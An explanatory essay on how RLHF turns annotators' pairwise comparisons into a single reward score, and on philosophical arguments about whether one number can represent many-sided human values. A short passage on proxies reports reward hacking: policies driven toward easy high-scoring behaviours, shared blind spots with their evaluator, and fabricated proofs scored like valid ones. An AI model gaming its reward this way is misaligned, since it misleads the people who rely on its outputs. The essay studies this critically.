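# How Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Compresses Human Values into a Single Reward Score

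## How human comparisons become a reward score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements of a language model's writing to train it towards responses they prefer. Before RLHF, developers train the model on a very large body of writing to predict the next word. A model trained only this way may well follow a question with more questions instead of answering it. In RLHF, annotators compare pairs of responses, and developers use their choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give responses a numerical score. They then train the language model further to produce responses with high scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes RLHF as the predominant method for aligning language models, which means making them behave as people want.

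During that last stage, one number per response represents everything the annotators care about, including whether the response is true, safe, tactful and not too long. Several researchers have argued that a single number (a scalar) is too limited to represent all of this. The strength of their argument depends on what the number measures and how developers obtain it.

### From hand-written rewards to learned ones

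In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more. In a video game the reward can be the points, but most tasks have no points. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. It is unclear how to write either goal as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula often rewards behaviour that people don't want. So the researchers showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, asked which clip was better, and fitted a reward function to the answers. With about an hour of this feedback, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which they had no workable formula. They asked for comparisons rather than absolute scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some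 tasks, and comparisons were just as useful for learning what people preferred.

Text raises the same difficulty. Developers once trained summarisation models to imitate human-written summaries and graded the results with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues called both methods "rough proxies" for summary quality and replaced them with a reward learned from human comparisons. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, people rated the trained model's summaries of news articles above the human-written reference summaries, even after an adjustment for length.

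Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to instructions of every kind. Their InstructGPT models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. Annotators preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many. A learned reward was therefore a clear improvement on what came before. Its critics accept this but dispute how far the improvement goes.

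### From a pair of responses to a score

Ouyang and colleagues documented closely how they trained InstructGPT, and later descriptions follow the same outline. They first trained GPT-3 on demonstrations that annotators had written for about 13,000 prompts. They then sampled several responses from the resulting model for each of about 33,000 prompts. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, so four responses gave six pairs and nine gave thirty-six.

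Annotators can often express more than the final comparison data includes. Christiano and colleagues let people say that two clips were equally good or that they could not compare them, but excluded the pairs people could not compare. In *Lecture 8* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert describes an eight-point scale from the early work on Anthropic's Claude models, which annotators used to mark how much better one response was than the other. He adds that almost all developers reduce such answers to a chosen response and a rejected one before training.

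The reward model is a converted language model. A language model turns text into an internal representation, a long list of numbers that encodes information about the text, and its last layer turns that list into a probability for each possible next word. Ouyang and colleagues removed the last layer and trained the network to output one number for a prompt and response together. In the usual design, a new linear layer computes this score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. Any information the representation contains about accuracy, tone or risk can influence the score, but the model outputs only the sum.

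Annotators supply choices and the reward model has to supply numbers. The link between the two is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, now known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt. If the scores are equal, the probability that A is preferred is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's lead over B grows. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

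If 60% of annotators prefer A, the formula gives a reward gap of r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap is about 2.20 for a 90% majority and 4.60 for a 99% majority.

Nobody enters these gaps by hand. Developers adjust the reward model's parameters until the choices that annotators made come out as probable as possible. For each pair, the quantity that training reduces (the loss) is

loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected) = ln(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

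and training lowers the average over all pairs. Take ten annotators, six of whom choose A and four B. If the reward model gives both responses the same score, the average loss is 0.693. With a gap of 0.41 in A's favour it falls to 0.673. With a gap of 2, which amounts to a forecast that 88% will choose A, it rises to 0.927. The minimum lies exactly at the gap that matches the vote, and so the reward model is in effect a forecaster of votes. A lead of 0.41 means that A would win about six comparisons in ten. Both responses might still be dreadful.

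The formula and the loss use only the difference between two scores. Scores of 0 and 0.41 fit the vote as well as scores of 100 and 100.41, so the scale has no natural zero and a score on its own has no meaning. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by convention, shifting the scores until the annotators' own demonstrations averaged zero. The shift can also differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) counts two reward functions as equivalent when they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, because they predict the same choices. The comparisons therefore can't show that a response to a medical question is better than a response to a request for a poem, even if its score is higher. This does not harm training, since equivalent reward functions also lead to the same best policy.

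The formula predicts choices between responses that no annotator compared. If A beats B in 60% of comparisons and B beats C in 60%, the score gaps add up to 0.81, and the formula gives A a 69% chance of beating C. Because the gaps add, a limited set of comparisons can produce a complete ranking. But this additivity is an assumption about people, and their actual choices between A and C may not fit it.

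### From scores to a trained model

In the last step the language model becomes the policy, a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Training aims to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

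where x is the prompt and y the response. The second term is the KL penalty. It takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the number β sets its weight. Its main purpose is to hold the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Without it, according to Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, language models under this sort of training often end up producing nonsense.

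Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the known formula for the policy that maximises the objective above and rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the policy. The reward of a response is then β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for that response and the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two responses' rewards. This gives developers a loss for training the policy directly on the annotators' comparisons. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with simpler implementation and more stable training.

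Direct preference optimisation changes nothing in the assumption about people. Each response still has one score, now implicit in the policy's probabilities, and differences between scores still have to account for the choices. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, their version can represent every class of reward functions that the Bradley–Terry model allows. An objection to the single score therefore applies to both methods. (Written principles, rubrics and checkable rewards change where the judgement comes from, which is a separate matter.)

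### The score as a proxy

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimises instead of what they actually want. For example, a school may focus on raising exam results rather than on learning. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalises this idea.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* describes a designer with a true reward function that the trained system does not know, so the system optimises an approximation of it. The paper's example of an approximation is a neural network fitted to people's choices, as in RLHF. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define a "proxy gap" as the true reward minus the proxy reward, and call a proxy misspecified when it fails to rank responses as the true objective would. Ranking is the safer criterion here because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so adding a constant to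 every score changes the proxy gap but not the ranking. Both definitions assume that the true objective gives each response one number, which some critics of RLHF deny.

Between what people value and what a trained model does there are three places where things can go wrong.

People's judgements do not always reflect their values. Spizzirri (2025) points out in *The Specification Trap* that a person who picks one response over another may be acting on a deep ethical commitment, a passing whim, a wish to conform or a misreading of the options, and that the recorded choice is the same in every case. Judgements also depend on instructions. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness when they collected training data, but asked annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same person could reverse a judgement without any change in values. Some judgements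 are also mistaken. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

Even sincere and well-informed comparisons carry little information about how much better one response is. Casper and colleagues imagine an annotator who always sees a value of 1 in responses of type A. In responses of type B, the annotator sees a value of 10 in 40% of cases and overlooks the value in the other 60%. B's average is 4, four times that of A, but A wins 60% of the comparisons and so gets a reward score 0.41 higher than B's.

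Another problem is that the comparisons are sparse, and a reward model has to generalise from them to new responses, prompts and people, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Ouyang and colleagues tested generalisation to new people by training reward models on four groups of annotators and trying them on a fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of annotators in the training groups and 69.6% of those in the group left out. The drop was small, but all the groups came from one team that the company had screened and instructed. The annotators agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so no model could have come near 100%, and the figures do not show how much of the shortfall was due to the model.

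The last gap is between scores and trained behaviour. A reward model can predict choices well on ordinary responses but fail on the unusual ones that a policy finds when searching for high scores. Lambert therefore calls the accuracy of a reward model "a proxy for a proxy". Halpern and colleagues likewise argue that the reward model matters only through the policy it produces, and that its good properties need not carry over to that policy. Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF in nearly the same way, into problems with the feedback, the reward model and the policy.

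### The argument against a single score

Casper and colleagues also gave an early systematic critique of the single score. They call the standard way of fitting a reward model to human values "a doubly-misspecified problem". They argue first that a reward function represents even one person's preferences badly, because those preferences are intricate, change over time and depend on circumstances that the training examples leave out. Second, fitting one reward function to many people treats their differences as noise, so the majority's preferences prevail. Casper and colleagues class both problems as fundamental, meaning that a full solution would need a method that is no longer a form of RLHF, though they add that the line between fundamental and tractable problems is soft.

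With the additions of later authors, the argument has six premises:

1. Human values have many dimensions.
2. What people value in a response depends on context.
3. People dispute which values should count, and for how much.
4. A reward model gives each response one score, which it derives from a limited set of comparisons.
5. Something important goes missing between the values and the score.
6. Training a policy against the score makes the damage worse.

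Wang and colleagues recently proposed the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. It holds that when complex, context-dependent values are reduced to a simple score, several different behaviours end up with the same score, and strong optimisation then drives the policy towards whichever of them is easiest to produce. They also propose that the policy and its evaluator adapt to each other and settle on shared blind spots. Halpern and colleagues focus on disagreement among annotators. They argue that standard methods treat annotators as interchangeable, and that when annotators really disagree, fitting a reward combines their preferences, whether or not anyone intended it to.

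The premises need different kinds of support. The fourth describes how developers build the software, and nobody contests it. The third can be partly checked by measurement. Casper and colleagues collect agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three RLHF projects, some between annotators and some between annotators and researchers. But a low rate can also come from haste or unclear instructions, so it does not by itself show that people disagree about values. Ouyang and colleagues had already written that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers, and not to any broader notion of "human values".

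Most of the difficulty is in the fifth premise, which does not follow from the first four. A flat has a size, a location and a view, yet its single price works well for many purposes. To show that reducing many dimensions to one number causes a serious loss, critics must also say what the number fails to preserve, and they disagree about this. In Wang and colleagues' formal version, the true objective is itself one number, computed from many features such as truthfulness, tone and safety. The loss arises because the learned score estimates that number badly, for instance by rating a valid proof and a fabricated one alike, so a better reward model would reduce it. Spizzirri, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, holds that basic values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so there are no correct weights for a reward model to find.

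If a reward model ranks responses wrongly in an experiment, that supports Wang and colleagues' position but gives little support to Spizzirri's, because a poorly fitted score would fail in the same way even if a perfect score were possible.

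## What "values" means here, and in what sense they have many dimensions

Whether a perfect single score could exist depends on what it would measure, and research papers rarely define this. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. The sample was skewed towards that result because they drew it from papers citing four well-known works, most of them about RLHF. The philosophical questions were also hard to code. Two readers judging whether a paper treated value as one thing or several agreed only 54% of the time. Still, much of the research that aims to align models with values measures preferences instead.

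### From a value to a click

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to review her plan for a café. One response praises the plan, and another warns that the rent will use up her savings in five months. She is tired and enjoys the praise, so she marks the first response as better.

She believes that people should be honest with each other even when it hurts, and she holds to this at work and at home, so it is one of her values. If she had slept well and checked the rent, she would want the warning, so the warning is her considered preference. The praise gets her momentary approval, and she chooses it. Keeping her savings is in her interest, whether or not she wants to hear about them. Training uses only her choice. In RLHF, the person choosing is also usually a paid annotator who follows a company's instructions and has no personal stake in the answer.

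The word "value" has two senses. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) uses it as psychologists do, for abstract principles that people hold across situations and that guide their trade-offs. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) uses it for what is actually good or bad and ought to be promoted. The two senses differ whenever the principles people hold are bad ones. Gabriel accepts, though, that in practice developers can align a system only with some set of beliefs about value.

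Gabriel also considers several other targets for alignment and finds problems with each. Revealed preferences, which people show through their behaviour, include wishes for things that harm the chooser, and wishes to control other people's private lives or see others fail. They also adapt to circumstances, so someone who has lived with long-term deprivation may ask for too little, a point Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen. The preferences a person would have if rational and informed avoid some of these errors, but an informed person can still want to do harm, and nobody can observe such preferences without first correcting the data. Interests deal better with self-harm, but stealing may be in someone's interest even though they are not entitled to steal.

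Casper and colleagues trace RLHF to the economic theory of revealed preferences, which infers what people want from what they do. They add that reward models learn from people's approval rather than from what benefits them, a difference that matters most when the benefit appears only later. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly notes that a person may click on a link online without gaining from it or expressing any value.

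*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that the problem lies in the concept of preference itself. Mathematically, a preference is only an ordering of two options, which can represent a disposition to choose, a liking, or an all-things-considered judgement. The paper calls preference a "thin" concept because it carries no information beyond "better". Honesty, humour and health are "thick" concepts because each both describes something and evaluates it. On the paper's account, people build preferences out of thick concepts by evaluating the options against separate standards, weighing the results against each other where they can, and then deciding. A recorded comparison contains only the final decision.

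Spizzirri's point that one recorded choice can have many motives therefore matters for prediction. The woman may choose differently next time if she picked the praise for its tone than if she picked it for its brevity.

A defender of reward models can answer that honesty and tone are features of a response, and that a reward function adds them up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find much merit in this view but raise two objections. First, it assumes that people can always weigh their values against one another, which is a question for utility theory. Second, many evaluative concepts are too structured to be features. Judging whether a research paper is novel, for example, requires comparing it with what is already known in its field. This second objection is weaker against a reward model made from a large language model, because such models, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe, seem to approximate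 the meaning of many evaluative words. A network may well represent honesty, but it is less clear that training on comparisons can capture how much honesty should count, and when.

### Choices as evidence

Nobody can observe values directly, and choices are arguably the best evidence of them. Gabriel grants that the revealed-preference approach uses data a system can get, and that welfare economists have studied it thoroughly. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) expects preference-based methods to stay important because behavioural data is abundant, but denies that such data can reliably show which values lie behind a choice.

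The reply is correct but incomplete, because annotators' choices are weaker evidence than the economic comparison suggests. Unlike a buyer, who gives up money, an annotator gives up nothing by clicking on one of two texts. The click is therefore closer to an opinion, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues class such comparisons as stated preferences. Any observed behaviour is also optimal under many different reward functions, and behaviour alone cannot even rule out that people act to frustrate their own wishes. Inferring values from choices therefore requires assumptions about how people go wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling people as sensible reasoners with limited time, which would give a decision made after long thought more weight than a hasty one, whereas the standard reward-model loss weights them equally.

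People's choices between AI responses can fail to reflect what they value. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) used a dataset in which people had written down what they wanted from AI and had also chatted with language models. Truthfulness was the most common request. The researchers checked 50 of the conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims. Nine of those responses contained at least one error, and in two cases the user picked the option with the most errors. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, and users did not always notice the errors. But a reward model trained on those two choices would learn to favour the less truthful response.

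### One value or several

Suppose the evidence were perfect. There would still be the question of what kind of thing it was evidence about.

Isaiah Berlin gave the best-known statement of value pluralism in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. On this view, people pursue several ultimate ends, including liberty, equality and justice, which can conflict, and no higher value decides between them. Berlin insisted that a society which gives up some liberty for the sake of equality has lost liberty, even if the exchange was right. Pluralists take this loss as a sign that the two values are distinct, because if only one thing mattered, nothing would be lost by choosing the option with more of it.

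Monists hold that a single value, such as happiness or welfare, explains the worth of everything else. On this view, honesty is good because people who can trust each other live better, and liberty is good because people mostly know what suits them. Monists can also explain regret without much difficulty, since someone who chooses a holiday in the mountains over one by the sea may miss the sea even though both holidays were for pleasure. Monism also explains more easily than pluralism how people can make trade-offs at all.

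Monism's weak point is explaining what the one value consists of. Gabriel reports that the most common accounts of well-being have many parts, such as health, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. If welfare is a list like this, the one value still contains many. A monist can avoid the list by saying that welfare is only pleasure, but must then accept that a friendship matters only for the pleasure it brings. Philosophers have not settled the dispute.

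The dispute matters less for reward models than one might expect, because even a monist about welfare has to work out how the accuracy, tone and length of a response affect welfare, and that relationship could be extremely complicated. In the 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes a separate argument that human values have many parts that no short formula captures, and that leaving out a single part can ruin the result. In his example, a powerful system that had every human value except the wish for novelty might find the best possible experience and replay it for ever.

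Yudkowsky's claim that value is complex concerns how long an accurate description of it would be. People often confuse this with pluralism, but a single intricate function that outputs one number could be complex in his sense. The further claim that a single omission is ruinous holds only if something optimises hard for the remaining parts of value and doing so does not also produce the missing part. A model trained to be helpful and clear, for example, will usually be polite without a separate reward for politeness. Gabriel more cautiously says that even a proxy that is "almost" right could have an optimum that is disastrous by the true standard.

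### Four things to count

Calling values "high-dimensional" can refer to the number of considerations that bear on a response, the number of factors needed to describe how people differ, the size of the reward model's internal representation, or the size of its output. These numbers can be very different.

Considerations are the most familiar kind of dimension. Kim and colleagues had a language model propose plain-language values, edited the proposals by hand, and ended with 142 values, 158 duties and 107 rights. Another team could merge or split the entries and get a different total, so considerations have no natural unit.

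People can share a long list of considerations and hardly differ. If everyone gave the same forty considerations the same weights, it would take no numbers at all to describe how one person's priorities depart from another's. If people cared only about brevity and warmth but balanced them differently, one number each would do. *LoRe* (2025), a method for fitting reward models to individual users, relies on such economy. As *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) sets it out, the reward for user u is

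r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

Here e(x, y) is the model's representation of the prompt and response, the K columns of V are directions that all users share, and w_u is a list of K weights for user u. Once V is fixed, fitting a new user requires estimating only K weights, which can be done with a handful of comparisons.

Any modern reward model has a large internal representation. It consists of 2,048 numbers in the small open model Gemma-2B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, according to *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Some of the content is recognisable. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) reports one feature inside a reward model that responds to calculation and programming, and another that responds to privacy, respect and responsible communication, based on descriptions written by a language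 model. Reward models therefore already contain the kind of high-dimensional space that Kim and colleagues maintain represents values best, so their claim may be right, but it is not an objection to reward models.

Only the output is low-dimensional. In symbols, the weighted sum that produces the score is r = w · φ, where φ is the internal representation and w the weights of the last layer. Two responses get the same score whenever

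w · (φ(A) − φ(B)) = 0

In a space of 2,048 dimensions, this equation rules out differences in one direction and allows them in the other 2,047. In a simpler case with two features, correctness at weight 2 and kindness at weight 1, a response with correctness 3 and kindness 1 scores 7, and so does one with correctness 1 and kindness 5.

The tie is correct if the two responses really are equally good, since a score is meant to discard detail. But that detail is sometimes needed later. For a user who puts kindness first, swapping the weights changes the scores to 5 and 11. Calculating these new scores requires the feature values, because the two original scores of 7 don't contain enough information. The reasons for each score still exist inside the reward model, where researchers can look for them, but the policy receives only the 7, which doesn't indicate whether its response was correct or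 kind.

### Attempts at a count

Luo and colleagues tried to recover separate dimensions from ordinary comparisons. They ran 550,000 pairs of responses, some labeled by people and some by a GPT model, through existing reward models. For each pair, they subtracted the representation of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the data varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each direction can serve as the last layer, or head, of a new reward model.

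They also give a mathematical reason to expect these directions to be preferences. Starting from the Bradley–Terry objective with a penalty on large weights, and assuming that the differences average zero, they derive

Σw = (2λ/c)w

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences and λ is the weight of the penalty. That would make w a principal component with variance 2λ/c. They leave c as an unspecified constant, but the approximation they use fixes it at −1/4. Since λ is positive, the variance would have to be negative, which is impossible, and the only solution left is w = 0. The reason is simple enough. A reward model learns largely from the average difference between chosen and rejected responses, and the derivation starts by setting that average to zero. So principal component analysis finds where pairs differ most, whether or not people care about the difference, and the case for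 the method rests on its results.

Luo and colleagues measured how often each of the first 100 heads ranked the preferred response higher in new pairs. With Gemma-2B, one head reached 96.4% on humour, while an ordinary single-score model trained on the same data reached 69.0%. Picking the best of 100 heads after seeing the test results overstates the method's accuracy. A second experiment avoided this by using five example pairs for each attribute to weight the heads. Average accuracy over five attributes was 90.0%, compared with 71.4% for the single score. However, heads with random directions, weighted in the same way, reached 84.8%. On this model, about 70% of the gain therefore came from having many directions and a few examples of what was wanted, and the rest came from the particular directions that the analysis found.

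Most of the strong heads came before number 40, and adding heads beyond 100 brought little improvement. This doesn't establish that preferences have between 40 and 100 dimensions, because the tests covered only nine attributes, too few to show whether a hundred distinct directions are useful. The attributes also overlapped, with a correlation of about 0.87 between the weights for storytelling and humour. And because the data pools everyone's choices, the count describes differences between responses, not between people.

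The number of interpretable features also depends on the method used to find them. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compared principal component analysis with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each input with a few active features out of many. When both were limited to 32 features, the autoencoder produced over four times as many features that a person could interpret.

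Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale approached the question from the other end, by reading what people said. Their dataset, PRISM, includes 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers across 75 countries, who described in two to five sentences how an AI should behave. One researcher coded all the answers with an adapted list of 51 values from earlier work on human values and AI, and a second coded a tenth of them independently. Of the 51 values, 41 received at least one request, but only ten reached 10% of respondents:

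| Value | Share of respondents who asked for it |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49% |
| Helpfulness, friendship and love | 23% |
| Utility | 22% |
| Politeness | 22% |
| Safety from danger or threat | 21% |
| Interpretability | 19% |
| Prudence | 18% |
| Customisation | 12% |
| Equality and social justice | 12% |
| Variety and diversity of views | 10% |

Even the leading entry, truth, meant different things to different people. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and some wanted facts that others would suppress as offensive. One could fairly count these as one value or three. Agreement between the two coders was moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People also disagreed about whether a trait was desirable. For example, a human-like manner drew 131 requests and 76 rejections.

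Despite the low percentages, the four people in five who did not mention politeness may still care about it. The answers averaged 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as what came to mind first. People may also leave out a quality because current models already have it. The study could not have found more than 51 values, because the list was fixed before the main coding began.

Suppose a better study found that five factors account for nearly all the differences between people's choices. A developer could then fit a reward model to a new user from very little data. This would not mean that people have only five values, since one factor can combine many considerations that tend to go together. It also would not show that a single score is enough. With just two factors, one user can rank the correct response first while another ranks the kind one first, and no single ranking agrees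 with both. Finding a large number of factors would not show that a single score is inadequate either, because a function of a thousand considerations can still put every response in the right order, if a right order exists.

A small count of dimensions could also leave out what matters most. Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much the data vary along them. Whether a response tells a suicidal user where to get help may decide one comparison in a hundred thousand, so it would add almost nothing to the variance and could rank low enough that a researcher drops it as noise.

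## When several values can be put on one scale

A single score can take account of any number of values, provided that it puts responses in the right order. For texts, some score will reproduce any ranking that meets two conditions. The ranking must be complete, so that of any two responses either one is better or they are equally good. It must also be transitive, so that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Scores are then easy to construct. Every text is a finite string of characters, so all possible texts fit into one numbered list, with shorter texts first and texts of equal length in alphabetical order. The score of a text x is

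u(x) = the sum of 1/2ⁿ over every n for which text number n is worse than x

Suppose A is better than B. By transitivity, every text worse than B is also worse than A. A's sum therefore includes every term in B's sum, plus at least the term for B itself, so A scores higher. Two equally good texts are better than the same texts, so they have the same score.

This means that having many values doesn't by itself rule out a single score. But it guarantees only that a correct score exists. A neural network might be unable to compute that score, and training on comparisons might never find it.

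### Adding chance

RLHF needs the distances between scores to be meaningful, as well as their order, because a policy produces each response with some probability and training raises the average score. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 put three responses in the same order as scores of 1, 2 and 100. With the first set, a policy that always gives the middle response averages 2, and so does one that tosses a coin between the other two. With the second set, the coin toss averages 50.5, while the middle response still scores 2.

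In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when they have one. Their theorem is about preferences between gambles, which give each possible outcome a probability. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out its four conditions, or axioms. In plain words they are:

- **Completeness.** Of any two gambles, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
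- **Transitivity.** Preferences do not run in a circle.
- **Independence.** Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate, however the coin is weighted.
- **Continuity.** If the apple is best and the chocolate worst, some weighted coin toss between them is exactly as good as a banana for certain.

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can assign each outcome a number, its utility, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Only the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Suppose the apple has a utility of 1 and the chocolate has a utility of 0. If a banana is exactly as good as a 70% chance of the apple and a 30% chance of the chocolate, its utility is 0.7.

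The axioms allow any reason for a preference. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a self-driving taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If a designer could compare any two gambles over possible journeys, and those comparisons satisfied the axioms, the designer would already have put all three values on one scale.

Lambert describes the theorem as the result RLHF leans on to justify a single reward, and argues that essentially none of its conditions hold in practice. Annotators' preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, can run in circles when the choices are complex, and have many dimensions. The last of these breaks no axiom. The others are real difficulties, although Bowling and colleagues have an answer to similar findings from psychology, which is that a person's goals can be consistent even if the behaviour that serves them is not. Their answer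 protects the idea of a correct score better than it protects reward models, which learn from the behaviour. (Circles can also appear when developers pool the votes of people who are each perfectly consistent.)

RLHF also differs from the theorem's setting because annotators never choose between gambles, and their comparisons carry little information about how much better one response is. For example, 99% of annotators might prefer a response without a spelling mistake to the same response with one, while 60% prefer a response that warns about a dangerous drug combination to one that leaves the warning out. The Bradley–Terry formula would then give the correct spelling about eleven times the value of the warning, even if every annotator would think that absurd. This is an error in measuring the right score, and it doesn't settle whether a right score exists.

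### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning researchers have debated the same question in terms of the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton formulated in 2004. It holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of one numerical reward. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Sutton and three colleagues, led by David Silver, went further and proposed that intelligence itself serves to maximise reward. They also wrote that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives.

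Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that weighted combinations miss some sensible trade-offs. Suppose three responses are marked out of ten for accuracy and kindness. The first gets 10 and 0, the second 0 and 10, and the third 4 and 4. If the two weights add up to 1, one of the lopsided responses always scores at least 5 and the balanced response always scores 4, so no weighting can pick the balanced one. The objection applies only to weighted sums. Scoring each response by its lower mark also produces a single score, and it picks the balanced response, with scores of 0, 0 and 4. A reward model could learn such a rule, because the layers before its final weighted sum can compute more complicated functions of the text.

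Vamplew and colleagues also object that no single number can represent a lexicographic ordering, in which one value has strict priority and a second only breaks ties. This is true when both values vary continuously. Each level of the first value would then need its own separate interval of the number line to hold all the levels of the second. Each interval would contain at least one fraction, but there are too few fractions for this, because fractions can be put in a numbered list and continuous levels cannot. Texts can also be put in a numbered list, so a single number can represent any lexicographic ordering of them. For example, if avoiding safety violations comes first and helpfulness, scored from 0 to 10, comes second, then subtracting 11 from the helpfulness score of each response that breaks a safety rule puts all responses in the right order.

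They also argue that a system that learns about several objectives separately can adapt quickly when its goals change, while a system that receives only the total cannot. This is a good reason to keep the objectives separate, as in the earlier case of a user who puts kindness before correctness, but it is not evidence that one number fails to represent a fixed goal.

Bowling and colleagues proved which conditions the hypothesis requires, assuming that goals are preferences between possible courses of events, but they neither confirmed nor refuted it. The four axioms suffice if the reward at each step may depend on everything that has happened so far. Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, and this requires a fifth axiom. Roughly, adding the same first step to two courses of events may change the strength of the preference between them only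 by a factor that depends on that step. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, likewise concludes that the truth of the hypothesis depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

Many proofs that rewards cannot express certain tasks are about Markov rewards, and some of these have little bearing on RLHF. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider someone who prefers a reliable 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. They prove that in general no Markov reward can express the standard forms of this caution. They note an exception for environments shaped like a tree, where paths branch and never rejoin. Writing has this shape, because each added word produces a new text. In the usual set-up that Casper and colleagues describe, the reward model scores the output as a whole, so a developer can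 replace each score with its square root. The reliable response is then worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66 on average. Skalse and Abate doubt that the exception is much use, because a designer would need to know the environment in detail. This is a minor problem for a single written response, since the environment is just the text so far.

The limits of a single reward become more serious when a language model operates software. Skalse and Abate study modal tasks, which depend on what a system could have done as well as on what it did. Their example is the instruction to always be able to return to the start. An ordinary reward can express this instruction in any one environment, but no single reward can express it in all of them. A user who asks a model to keep every change to a computer reversible is giving a similar instruction, for a machine the developers have never seen.

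Scoring whole responses makes the fifth axiom mostly unnecessary. The first four still apply, and reasonable goals can violate three of them.

### Responses that resist ranking

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that the completeness axiom excludes incomparability, where neither option is better and the two are not equally good. Anyone who writes down a reward function therefore assumes that even a walk on the beach and a breakfast have a definite ranking.

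The usual argument for incomparability starts from an example by the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the general form, which the philosopher Ruth Chang named the small-improvement argument. Applied to the careers, it runs as follows:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
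2. A legal career with slightly higher pay is better than the original legal career.
3. The legal career with higher pay is still not better than the musical one.
4. So the two original careers are not equally good, because anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other.

Judgements about responses can follow the same pattern. Suppose someone asks for a poem to read at a father's funeral, and a model writes a solemn poem A and a funny, affectionate poem B, neither of which seems better. Repairing one clumsy line in A gives A+, which is better than A but still not better than B. No scores fit these judgements. A and B must have equal scores because neither is better, and A+ must score higher than A, so A+ must also score higher than B, even though it is not better.

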